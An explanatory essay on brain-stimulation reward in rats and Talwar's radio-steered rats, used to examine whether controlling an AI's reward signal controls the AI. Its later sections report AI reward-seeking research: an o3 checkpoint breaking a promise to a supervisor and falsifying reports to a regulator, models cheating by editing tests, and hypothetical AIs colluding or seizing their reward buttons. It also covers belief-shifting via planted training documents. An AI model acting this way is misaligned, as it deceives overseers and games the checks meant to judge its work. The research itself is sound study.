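# Remote-controlled rats and the control of AI through its reward signal

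## Electrical stimulation of the brain as a reward

An electrical pulse to certain sites in the brain makes an animal repeat whatever it did just before, an effect called brain-stimulation reward. In 2002 Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues used it to steer rats by radio. Pulses that a rat felt as touches on its left or right whiskers signalled which way to turn, and a pulse elsewhere in the brain rewarded it for going that way. Some people infer from such animals that whoever controls the reward signal of an artificial intelligence (AI), the number that its learning process uses to strengthen behaviour, controls the AI. Whether this inference is sound depends partly on what the rewarding pulse does to a rat, which researchers had been studying for almost fifty years before Talwar's experiment.

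### The discovery

James Olds was a psychologist with little experience of physiology when he joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in 1953. He planned to stimulate the reticular formation, a region of the midbrain involved in sleep and waking, and see whether rats would seek or avoid the stimulation. Peter Milner, a graduate student, taught him the surgery. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), the electrode in Olds's first rat missed its target and ended up well forward of the midbrain.

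Olds described what followed in a 1956 article, which *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) quotes. The rat moved about in a large box with lettered corners, and Olds gave it a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to corner A. It returned several times, then wandered off and fell asleep, but the next day it seemed even more interested in the corner. Olds at first took this for curiosity. Then he tried to draw the rat away by giving it a pulse for every step towards corner B, and it got there within five minutes. After that he could send it to almost any spot in the box by rewarding each step in the right direction with a short pulse and arrival with a longer series. Olds was therefore steering a rat by brain stimulation at the start of this research, though he did it over a wire and gave no cue to show the rat beforehand which action would earn the reward.

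Olds next put the rat on a T-shaped platform and stimulated it for turning right. It learned to do so every time, and when he switched the rewarded side, it eventually learned to turn left. In the last of these early tests, he withheld food for 24 hours, baited both arms with mash, and stimulated the rat halfway down the right arm. The rat ran to that point and stopped, never going on to the food.

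Olds and Milner measured the effect with a Skinner box, a small chamber with a lever. Each time the rat pressed the lever, it sent current to its own brain, which researchers call self-stimulation. This is the usual picture behind the word "wireheading", which in AI means obtaining reward by acting on its source instead of doing the task. The first rat took two to five minutes to learn and then pressed about once every five seconds. When Olds cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Once the current was back on, one pulse given without a lever press was enough to start it pressing again.

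### The 1954 results and the later map

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported on 15 male rats with electrodes at various sites. The design and figures given here come from SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. Each rat had three hours a day with the current on, then half an hour with it off, for two to four days. The experimenters counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat responded at least once.

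| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |
| Four other sites | 4 | 0–11% | 3–14% |

The septal rats provide the main evidence that stimulation can be a reward. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate are nearly as informative, because they pressed only when the lever did nothing, which suggests that the pulse punished them. The effect of the current therefore depended on where it was applied, and was not simply to make rats restless. But most sites were tested in only one or two rats, too few to show where in the brain the effect is centred. The measure also has a low ceiling, since a rat that pressed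 twice a minute could score as high as one that pressed a hundred times a minute.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, counted how often rats pressed a pedal. Without any reward, they pressed it about 25 times in their first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. Rewarding pulses raised the rate to 200 or more, even in the first hour. The rate depended on the site stimulated: about 200 an hour at the front of the forebrain, 400 to 1,100 in the anterior hypothalamus, often around 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 in part of the midbrain. In an early attempt at a random sample of 76 sites, rats sought stimulation at 36 and avoided it at 11.

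Further mapping put the focus of the effect in the medial forebrain bundle (MFB), a tract of nerve fibres that runs from the smell-related areas at the front of the brain, along the outer edges of the hypothalamus, to the midbrain. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a report from the University of Michigan, calls the bundle the focus because the weakest current there produced the most pressing. Rats pressed as often as 10,000 times an hour for stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, where the bundle runs, against about 500 for the olfactory cortex under the same conditions. The likely reason is that the fibres are tightly packed in the lateral hypothalamus, so one electrode tip can excite many of them, whereas in the septal area the bundle has split into smaller strands.

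### Strengthening, wanting and liking

A pulse that brings a rat back to the lever might strengthen the act just before it, create a desire for more pulses, or feel pleasant. Counting lever presses cannot distinguish between these effects, because each would produce more pressing.

In Olds's experiments, the free pulse that woke the first rat did not follow a press, so it cannot have strengthened pressing, yet the rat began pressing again. Either the pulse made the rat want more, or the rat learned from it that the current was back on. Rats also pursued the current as a goal when they had not just received any. Olds ran hungry rats through a maze to a pedal that stimulated their brains. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the following days, though they had received no pulse since the day before.

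The fact that a rat presses for stimulation does not prove that it feels pleasure. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds's later account for general readers, describes sites, found by Warren Roberts, where a rat would press very rapidly for stimulation but would also escape from the box if it could, so pressing at those sites is poor evidence of pleasure.

Neuroscientists now distinguish "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. They put both terms in quotation marks because neither need be conscious. To measure "liking" in an animal, they squirt a taste into its mouth and film its face. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws for sugar, and gape at bitter quinine. Human infants react in much the same way. Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*,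 argue that these reactions are not mere reflexes to sweetness, because hunger increases the positive reactions to the same sugar and pairing the sugar with nausea turns them into disgust.

This test showed that rats can "like" a reward without "wanting" it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain regions most associated with reward. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they showed normal "liking" when experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths.

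In an experiment by Berridge and Elliot Valenstein, which Castro and colleagues also report, electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus made rats eat over four times as much food. It did not increase their "liking" of sugar, and if anything they showed more disgust. Injecting opioids into certain small "hotspots" does increase "liking". One of these hotspots, in a region called the ventral pallidum, measures about 0.8 cubic millimetres.

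Results in people are similar. The drug L-DOPA, which raises brain dopamine, does not increase ratings of pleasure in ordinary volunteers, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. Robinson and Berridge also describe a study in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose and another for salt water. The users insisted that both were worthless placebos, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more than the other.

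One objection, from *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, is that such splits are departures from the norm and often involve artificial interference with dopamine systems. That may well be true of ordinary life, but the objection is weakest for an electrode in the hypothalamus, which is itself artificial interference. Critics of the incentive-sensitization theory also cite brain scans in which heroin produced a euphoric high without any detectable release of dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that the people scanned were on methadone after about a decade of heroin use, and that such scans detect only large changes. The critics may yet show that dopamine matters less to the wanting of opioids than the theory holds, but a high without dopamine does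 not support equating dopamine with pleasure.

None of this proves that rewarding pulses feel like nothing. The facial test measures how much a rat likes sugar during stimulation, not how much it likes the stimulation. According to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a few human patients with electrodes that their doctors believed were in the MFB region reported "extreme euphoria". It is safer to conclude that a high rate of pressing establishes reinforcement and strongly suggests wanting, but that separate evidence is needed to show pleasure.

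### Stimulation against food, water and pain

Popular accounts often describe rats as giving up everything for the lever, and considerable evidence supports this. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave increasingly painful shocks to their feet to reach the next three pulses of brain stimulation. Well-fed rats tolerated far more pain for the stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food tolerated for food. In 1958 Olds judged the drive to be at least twice as strong as a day's hunger "in some cases". He later wrote that the rats tolerated four times as much foot shock, and he left out the qualification.

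The same account describes rats that could eat for only 45 minutes a day, just long enough to eat what they needed to stay healthy. When they could also get brain stimulation in the box, they almost entirely stopped eating and would have starved if the experimenter had not intervened.

The site of the electrode matters a lot here too. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed the lever about 1,000 times in a one-hour session. When it had the lever for 24 hours, it still pressed only about 1,000 times in total. It had become satiated, which rats with hypothalamic electrodes apparently never did. Hunger also changed the rate of pressing at some sites. At one current strength, one rat pressed three times as often when it was hungry. At those sites, the effect of the stimulation seems to have depended partly on hunger, the motive it was supposed to override.

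Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, ran the most careful of these experiments. They began with 22 rats and dropped six that would not press more than 50 times in ten minutes for stimulation. The other 16 went without water for 23½ hours a day and learned to press a lever for it, 0.1 millilitres at a time, in a daily 30-minute session. Then, for four days, a second lever on the opposite wall delivered brain stimulation during the same half-hour. After a two-week rest, the experimenters repeated the procedure with hungry rats and food pellets.

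Eight rats neglected food and almost totally neglected water. Seven of them had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle (MFB), and one had an electrode in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region where the bundle's fibres converge. The other eight rats, none of which had an electrode in the MFB, kept pressing for both food and water.

Rossi and Stutz tested whether the pulses switched off hunger and thirst. They recorded each rat's pattern of self-stimulation and later played the same pulses back to it, whatever it was doing, while only the food or water lever worked. These pulses did not reduce its pressing for food or water. The rats could still want both, but they passed them up when pressing the other lever brought an immediate pulse.

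Stimulation can override severe hunger and thirst, but in this experiment it did so in half of the animals, after the least responsive ones had already been excluded. Rossi and Stutz caution that the rats that deprived themselves had also pressed faster for stimulation before the test began, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the stimulation site from the strength of the reward. The test also gave the rats only half an hour's access to a lever, and the pulses arrived immediately. The results support the claim that rats often prefer MFB stimulation to food under these conditions, but not that stimulation overrides every other motive.

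### A rule for learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training in which actions followed by a high reward number become more likely. One of the simplest rules for it keeps a single number, V, as the learner's running estimate of the reward that an action brings:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward just received, and the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the error, the amount by which the reward exceeded the estimate. The rule moves V a fraction α of the way towards r.

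A learner that has never pressed a lever starts with V = 0. If α = 0.5 and r = 1, the first press raises V to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. The second press closes half of the remaining gap between V and r, giving 0.75, and the third gives 0.875. The steps shrink because each reward is less surprising than the last. If the reward then stops, r = 0 and the next three presses lower V to about 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11. If the learner presses less as V falls, it behaves roughly like Olds's first rat, which pressed about seven times after he cut the current and then gave up.

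The rule does not explain why a free pulse started that rat pressing again. A free pulse follows no press, so it leaves the V for pressing unchanged. A fuller model would need to include the animal's state, such as its appetite, or what the animal takes the pulse to mean.

A larger omission is that the rule describes learning but does not by itself specify what the learner wants. In the equation, r is an input that changes V, and the learner need not represent r, foresee it or prefer more of it. A program could apply the rule and press whenever V exceeded 0.3, and it would have a record of past rewards but no aim of getting them. A rat that craved the pulse and a rat that pressed only out of habit could produce the same series of values. Olds's grounds for thinking that his rats wanted the stimulation came from the maze and the electrified grid, where they had to go out of their way or suffer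 to get it.

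## How the remote-controlled rats were trained and steered

The remote-controlled rats came out of research on artificial limbs. John Chapin's laboratory at the State University of New York in Brooklyn had already used signals from a rat's brain to move a robotic arm, but a person with such an arm would also need to feel what it touched. According to Moore's *The Brain as User Interface*, the laboratory therefore wanted to know how well a rat could understand a touch produced by electrical stimulation of its brain. *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (Talwar, Xu and colleagues, 2002) reported the result in two pages of *Nature*. Most of the details below come from the team's much fuller patent, *Method and apparatus for guiding movement of a freely roaming animal* (Chapin, Talwar and colleagues, 2011).

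### The equipment

The team used five female rats. Surgeons placed three pairs of steel wires, each a tenth of a millimetre thick, in each rat's brain. One pair went into the MFB, and the other two went into the areas of the left and right cortex that process touch from the whiskers. Experiments began five days later.

Each rat wore a 28-gram backpack, about the size of a matchbox, with a radio receiver, a battery and a cheap microprocessor. The operator pressed one of three laptop keys, one for each brain site, and the backpack sent a train of pulses to the electrodes there. A typical train had ten half-millisecond pulses of 80 microamperes, at 100 pulses per second, and lasted about a tenth of a second. The patent gives the range as up to 500 metres in one passage and 300 metres in line of sight in another.

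Before taking the rats outside, the team checked that the pulses worked as a reward. They put the rats in a chamber where each press of a lever sent a train of pulses to the MFB. All the rats pressed continuously, some at up to 150 times a minute over a 20-minute period, which is close to the highest rates of self-stimulation that earlier researchers had recorded. Once the rats left the chamber, the operator decided when they received the pulses.

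### Training in the maze and in the open

Training took ten sessions. The operator first taught the rats to keep moving forward by rewarding them at rates from about once every three seconds to three times a second. According to Science News' *Rescue Rat*, Talwar said they worked this out in "5 or 10 minutes".

The rats then learned to turn in a figure-eight maze. As a rat approached a turning point, the operator stimulated one of its whisker areas as a cue and rewarded the rat if it turned the correct way. After a week's training, the rats turned on cue without reward, according to innovations-report's *Here come the Ratbots*.

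The maze made this easier, because it offered only a few places to turn. The team then moved the rats to open ground, where they could go in any direction at any moment. All of them still ran forward and turned immediately on cue. They averaged 0.3 metres a second and worked for up to an hour, at which point the team ended the test. On one course, the operator steered a rat in a slalom around four obstacles.

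A left turn during training went roughly as follows:

1. The rat runs forward, and the operator sends a rewarding train to the MFB every so often to keep it going.
2. The operator presses the key for the right whiskers. The system takes about 50 milliseconds to transmit and carry out a command.
3. The backpack sends five pulses, ten milliseconds apart, to the area of the cortex that processes touch from the right whiskers. The rat feels a touch on the right side of its face, as if it had brushed against a barrier.
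4. The rat turns left, away from the apparent barrier.
5. The operator sends a train of pulses to the MFB. This rewards the turn and also prompts the rat to run on in its new direction. Had the rat turned right, the operator would have withheld the reward.

Accounts differ on which touch signalled a left turn. Moore, Science News and VOA's *Scientists Unveil 'Roborats'* (2002) report that the rats turned towards the side where they felt the touch, whereas the patent has them turning away from it. The patent is more likely to be right, since it is the team's own description and fits the way a rat avoids an obstacle. The confusion may have arisen because each side of the brain processes touch from the whiskers on the opposite side of the face, so "stimulating the left" can mean the left whiskers or the left half of the brain.

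### Reward as a command to go forward

A rewarding pulse can also start an animal moving, as the free pulse did with Olds's first rat. Researchers call this effect priming. Chapin and colleagues observed that a pulse to the MFB reinforced running and also started and motivated more of it, so they used the reward as a command to go forward.

When a rat reached a high step, the operator sent extra pulses until it climbed up or down, and harder obstacles generally took more pulses. On one course, a rat climbed a vertical ladder, crossed a narrow ledge, went down a flight of steps, passed through a hoop and descended a 70-degree ramp. The ramp took two rounds of rapid stimulation. In a later patent application, *Method and apparatus for teleoperation, guidance and odor detection training* (2009), Chapin, Hanson and colleagues proposed setting a rat's running speed by the rate of medial forebrain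 bundle stimulation.

A pulse at the foot of a ladder is better described as making the rat more eager to move than as rewarding it for climbing, because the pulse comes before the climb. The rat's past training and the terrain determined where it went. The operator did not need to know how a rat climbs a ladder, because the rat could solve problems of terrain by itself. Chapin and colleagues counted this among the advantages of a rat over a robot.

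### Where the rats went and where control stopped

The operators guided rats through pipes, along raised runways, up trees and over piles of collapsed concrete. They also sent the rats across brightly lit open arenas, which rats normally avoid. In autumn 2001 the team took rats to a site in San Antonio, Texas, where the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tests robots. The rats also walked along a railway track there.

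The team also tried to distract the rats with people, loud noises and food such as cheese. With enough stimulation, the rats stayed on task, and Chapin told Moore that they were "having too much fun to eat anything", even chocolate. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a piece of cheese is presumably less tempting than a meal after a day without food. When Rossi and Stutz offered very hungry rats a choice between food and stimulation, half kept pressing for food.

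According to innovations-report, even continuous stimulation of the MFB could not make a rat jump from a dangerous height. It does not give the height or the number of attempts, so the exact limit is unknown. Talwar said elsewhere that extra stimulation sometimes overcame a rat's hesitation and sometimes did not. He also told innovations-report, "They're not zombies, they work with their instincts," although the rats acted against an instinct when they entered bright arenas. The evidence indicates that reward could outweigh a rat's caution about light, but not its fear of a dangerous fall.

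The radio signal cut out when rats crawled into tunnels in DARPA's test pile of rubble, so the operator could no longer cue or reward them. Chapin proposed sending in many rats, each of which would relay the signal to the next.

### Forcing a movement instead of rewarding it

Willett points out in *Ratbots* that researchers had experimented with electronic control of animals for decades before 2002. In the best-known case, the Yale physiologist José Delgado stopped a charging bull in the 1960s by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. The stimulation acted directly on the behaviour and did not reward the bull for stopping, so the bull had nothing to learn and no choice to make. Talwar's operators could not control a rat this way, because the rat had to be trained to understand their cue and could still ignore it.

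Some later work on rats has moved towards Delgado's approach. In *Ratbot navigation using deep brain stimulation in ventral posteromedial nucleus*, Khajei, Shalchyan and Daliri (2019) made rats turn their heads involuntarily by stimulating part of the thalamus. All five rats responded, but three turned the same way whichever side the current was on. Only the other two could be steered, and the experimenters restricted their food and water to get them to move forward.

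*A Novel Method for the Locomotion Control of a Rat Robot* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to avoid learned cues. Rats need one to two weeks to learn the whisker commands, and trainers must avoid accidentally rewarding the wrong movement. The response fades, so the rats need retraining every few days. The operator also cannot set the angle of a turn precisely, because the rat decides how far to turn away from an imaginary obstacle.

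Li and colleagues stimulated the nigrostriatal pathway, a tract involved in controlling movement, in six rats. Stimulating one side of the brain made a rat turn immediately toward the opposite side, with no training. The turn grew with the current, from about 34 degrees at 40 microamperes to about 232 degrees at 90. To make rats climb a slope, the researchers stimulated the ventral tegmental area, and the rats stopped as soon as the stimulation ended.

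They wanted a method that did not depend on reward. The turns are good evidence that they succeeded, since the side and strength of the current determined the movement without any learning. The climbing is less convincing, because the ventral tegmental area is part of the brain's reward system, and the current may have driven the rats uphill much as Talwar's MFB pulses did.

### Other animals and automatic steering

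*Operant conditioning of rat navigation using electrical stimulation* (2010) describes an attempt to train 43 rats by reward (operant conditioning), using the same three brain sites as in 2002. Only 13 learned to tell the left cue from the right, so the success of all five rats in 2002 may give too favourable an impression of the method. Differences in surgery or training could account for some of the gap, but implanting these electrodes does not reliably produce a steerable rat.

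Researchers have also steered cockroaches, beetles, pigeons, geckos, goldfish and turtles. Zhou, Mei and colleagues (2022) review this work in *Progresses of animal robots* and find that the methods vary with the animal. In insects, researchers usually stimulate muscles, nerve clusters or sense organs. In mammals, they more often use sensations or emotions, including unpleasant ones. Some teams have steered rats by stimulating brain areas that produce fear, or stopped them by triggering a defensive reaction.

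The person at the laptop has also become less necessary. The original patent suggested that a computer could guide a rat much as an autopilot flies an aircraft, and alert a human if the rat strayed. Zhou and colleagues describe a system that translates spoken commands into pulses, and another that uses computer vision to plan a rat's route from its current position. Li and colleagues report that researchers have more recently used deep learning to reduce the need for manual commands. Where these systems still use whisker cues and MFB rewards, the rat must learn the same task as before.

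### Purposes and objections

Talwar told Science News that the January 2001 earthquake in Bhuj, India, and the terrorist attacks that September inspired the team to think of rats as rescuers. A rat could carry a camera into a collapsed building and find survivors by smell. The team also proposed training rats to find land mines by digging where they smelled explosives, assuming that a rat is too light to set off a mine. DARPA funded the research. The patent's list of uses includes stringing Christmas lights in trees, spying and urban assault.

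Robin Murphy, who develops search-and-rescue robots, doubted that the rats would help much in a disaster. She asked how an operator could guide a rat that was out of sight, and noted that disaster sites can be scorching hot or lack oxygen. She also told VOA that these sites contain human remains, which rats would treat as food, and that nobody had tested whether stimulation could overcome that temptation. Her last concern is reasonable, because rats vary a lot in how strongly they prefer stimulation to food.

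Other scientists questioned how new the work was. Randy Gallistel, a psychologist at Rutgers University, said in AP's *Scientists create remote-controlled rats* that it had been "obvious for decades" that such work was possible. He was right about the principle, since Olds had already sent a rat to almost any spot in a box by rewarding its steps. The 2002 experiment added cues inside the brain and removed the wires, which let an operator direct a rat across ground it had never seen.

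Much of the ethical worry was about using the system on people. Paul Glimcher, who studied the neurobiology of decisions at New York University, called it a "computer bridle" in *Scientists create remote-controlled rats* (Hotz, 2002). He thought it would almost certainly work in humans and could undermine a person's autonomy. Chapin thought any such use should be illegal.

Talwar accepted that debate was needed, but replied that the rats had normal lifespans and behaved like any other rats when they were not wearing the backpacks. CBHD's *computer directed animal navigation needs ethical compass*, a bioethics commentary, accepts that the experiment did not make the animals suffer, but argues that harm need not involve pain and that pleasure can also be used for control. It imagines an online game in which players make rats fight each other while a current to the reward centre cancels out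 the pain.

Gary Francione, an expert on animal welfare law, objected that a rat under someone else's control is no longer functioning as an animal. Talwar's remark about instincts is the best answer, because his rats could refuse a command and found their own way over obstacles. But that answer applies to steering by reward, and is much harder to defend when a current turns the rat's body directly. Talwar's point about lifespan also doesn't apply to all later work, since Li and colleagues killed their rats at the end of the experiments.

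## Does controlling the reward signal control an AI?

Talwar's operators decided when a rat received a rewarding pulse, and this let them send it up a ladder or across a bright arena. The inference to AI treats the rats as one case of a general rule, which rests on three premises:

1. The agent acts to obtain the reward signal.
2. The operator alone decides when to give it.
3. The operator can tell whether the agent's behaviour deserves it.

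If all three hold, the operator can reward the behaviour they want and nothing else, and so controls the agent.

The steered rats fit these premises well. The pulses kept them working for up to an hour, although their refusal to jump from a dangerous height suggests that reward was not their only motive. Only the person at the laptop could send a pulse, since the rats no longer had a lever. Anyone watching could also see whether a rat had turned left or right.

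However, the argument leaves out the cues that the rats needed. A reward comes after the behaviour, so it doesn't indicate what the agent should do next. Talwar's team used the whisker cues for that, and once trained, the rats turned on cue even without a reward. An AI's operator must also communicate what will earn the reward, and the AI must believe it.

### Who argues from the steered rat

The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the steered rat in his book *Homo Deus* to argue about human desire and free will, not AI. In the passage, reproduced in Goodreads' *Jasper's Quotes*, the rat turns left because she wants to, and she wants to because Talwar has pressed a switch. Harari doubts that it matters whether electrodes or other neurons make her neurons fire, and he imagines her citing her left turns as proof of free will. According to Eliason's notes on *Homo Deus*, Harari accepts that people,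 like dogs and parrots, can act on their desires, but denies that they choose them.

Harari's description differs from the experiment in two ways. He says the rats jumped from great heights, but according to innovations-report they would not do this. He also describes a switch that makes a rat want to turn left. Talwar had no such switch, and an operator who could create any desire at will would not need rewards. As far as anyone can tell, the rat wanted the reward, and the touch on its whiskers only showed how to get it.

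Few writers on AI seem to have used the steered rat as an analogy. They more often start from drugs or from a rat that stimulates itself, as The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) does. But a rat with its own lever decides when it gets a pulse, so its behavior cannot show that whoever controls the reward controls the agent. Talwar's rats are more like an addict who depends on a single dealer.

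### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes the premise that a trained AI acts to obtain reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward shapes a system's habits during training but does not necessarily become its goal. The program that pressed a lever whenever V exceeded 0.3 is a simple example. Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

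His main example is an AI that learns to put away trash because a person presses a reward button whenever it does. While the AI is tidying, its computations probably concern trash and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the AI later works out what the button does, it has no motive to press it, because no reward has ever followed a thought about the button. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead of the trash.

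One reply is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it must produce systems that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for animals that spread their genes, but did not produce animals that aim to do so. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then an agent that wants red objects will get as much reward as one that wants reward.

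Turner also considers mathematical proofs that some learning methods will eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. These proofs assume that the agent explores every option enough. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so the proofs do not show that it would ever discover how much reward it could get by pressing its own reward button.

These arguments show that training an AI on reward does not automatically make it want reward, but they are weaker as reasons to expect that it won't want reward. Turner compares wanting reward to wanting blue walls, which nobody would expect of an AI just because it had learned to tidy a blue room. But blue walls accompany success only in that room, whereas reward accompanies success in every task. Turner concedes that training on a wide range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward. Language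 models are also trained on text about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have such thoughts that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Partly for this reason, Turner now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect them to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

If he is right about a particular AI, its operator can use the reward signal to influence what the AI becomes but not to direct it afterwards, and promising it more reward would have no effect.

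### Byrnes's reward button

Turner limited his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. These make actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed, without using a model of the world to predict consequences. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed like the human brain, considers an agent that does have such a model and uses it to plan. In *Reward button alignment*, he argues that this agent would come to want a person to press a reward button, much as people come to want an addictive drug, if certain conditions held:

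- The operator actually presses the button a few times. Hearing about the button is not enough, just as people do not become addicted to a drug by hearing about it.
- The agent has no other source of reward, such as a curiosity drive, that is strong enough to compete.
- The agent can see the press, perhaps on video, so that a visible event always comes just before the reward.
- The agent already understands the world fairly well.
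- The operator has a record of pressing the button when promised.

Byrnes thinks that a few presses would be enough, because a planning agent does not need millions of trials. After one delicious meal at a restaurant, a person can work out how to get back there, including which bus to take.

The rats never saw anyone press a key, so on Byrnes's account they had no reason to care about the laptop, only about the pulse or the running and turning that came before it. He expects that if an AI's operator similarly hides the reward button, the AI would find sending a good email satisfying in itself.

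The operator could get a great deal of work done by promising to press the reward button. In Byrnes's example, the operator gives the AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if the AI turns it into $1 billion. The operator withdraws the money, then waits a year before pressing the button, to check for law-breaking or other "funny business". The operator needs competent lawyers and accountants for this, but doesn't need to be able to follow everything the AI does. The operator can therefore judge whether the AI deserves its reward if the results are easy to check.

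Other results are much harder to check. Byrnes considers asking the AI for a plan to make more powerful AI safe. Experts disagree strongly about what would work, so an operator might reward a plan that is convincing but wrong. The operator could have two copies of the AI argue for and against the plan and reward the more persuasive one, but Byrnes expects the copies to cooperate to get control of their reward buttons instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Byrnes quotes, that rewarding an AI for good outcomes depends on people being able to recognise them. Bostrom added that an AI might reasonably doubt that its operator would deliver the reward.

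One reader objected that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so an AI might get rid of its desire for the button. Byrnes replied that addicts feel this way because they have other desires, which his agent would lack. That is a fair answer for the agent he describes, but developers may not want to build an AI with a single motive. Byrnes himself calls the scheme "a terrible plan", because a sufficiently capable agent would try to seize the button.

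### The Apollo Research and OpenAI experiment

Language models fall between Turner's agents and Byrnes's. Developers commonly train them with policy-gradient methods, but the models can also reason in words about what will earn a high score. It is hard to tell from their ordinary behaviour whether they are trying to earn one. A model that aims to please its grader (the person, program or model that scores its output) will act just like one that aims to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended.

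Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell these apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they changed what a model believed its grader rewarded and measured how much its behaviour shifted to match. They call this dependence "reward-seeking".

To change the model's belief about what the grader rewarded, the researchers trained it further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers, written as though the new belief were true. They did not just state the belief in the prompt, because the model might have disbelieved it or realised it was being tested. The documents described what the grader rewarded but did not show AI systems acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy. The documents also gave another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, the opposite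 preference. Otherwise, the model might have followed the grader's preference only because it assumed that users shared it.

The team began with harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. For each question they trained two copies of the model, with the preferences of the grader and the other party swapped, and calculated:

gap = (rate of a style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the same style when the other party prefers it)

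A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The team measured it at four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a single reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. None had received safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, whether the other party was users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. When the team set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed much less. The model was therefore becoming more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

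They then tested a more important choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded task completion at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 runs.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
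|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at a rate close to 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not make an honest model dishonest. It mostly stopped when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership now supposedly wanted the task done. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after either set of documents, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty.

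In one transcript, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentioned that the leadership regarded broken commitments as failures. The model reasoned that the grader tested the code and would fail an honest refusal, so it made the promise and broke it. The team chose this transcript as a clear example, so it doesn't show how often a model reasons this way. But the pattern appeared again in a second experiment, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The two sets of documents again made a small difference to the early checkpoint and a large one to the late checkpoint.

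The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. When gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, chose between two ways of building a list, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. This fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward faster and more openly.

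Højmark and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short and simple. Models sometimes failed to recall the invented facts during a task, and the extra training may have changed them in other ways. A party the team did not test might influence the models more than the grader does. One set of documents may also have been more believable than another. This could exaggerate the grader's overall influence, but it would not explain why that influence grew between checkpoints.

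The experiment is good evidence that these checkpoints acted partly to obtain reward, as premise 1 requires, but it does not show that they were reward optimizers in Turner's sense. The team counts a model as reward-seeking whether it wants a high score for its own sake or for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. An operator could steer either kind of model for a while, but the second kind would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that could no longer affect it.

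### Steering by belief

Talwar's rats learned from real pulses, but in the o3 experiment the two copies behaved differently entirely because of text, without anyone giving or withholding a reward to cause the difference. This suggests, though the team did not test it, that someone can influence an AI by shaping its beliefs about reward, even without controlling the reward. An outsider might do this by planting documents in the text that a developer collects for training. An operator who controls the reward would have less influence than the argument in premises implies if the AI does not believe the operator.

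An outsider would probably find this hard to do. The team used roughly 4,600 documents to establish each party's preference, mixed in no other text, and had to revise the method many times before it worked reliably. A few false statements scattered through an ordinary training set might have no effect.

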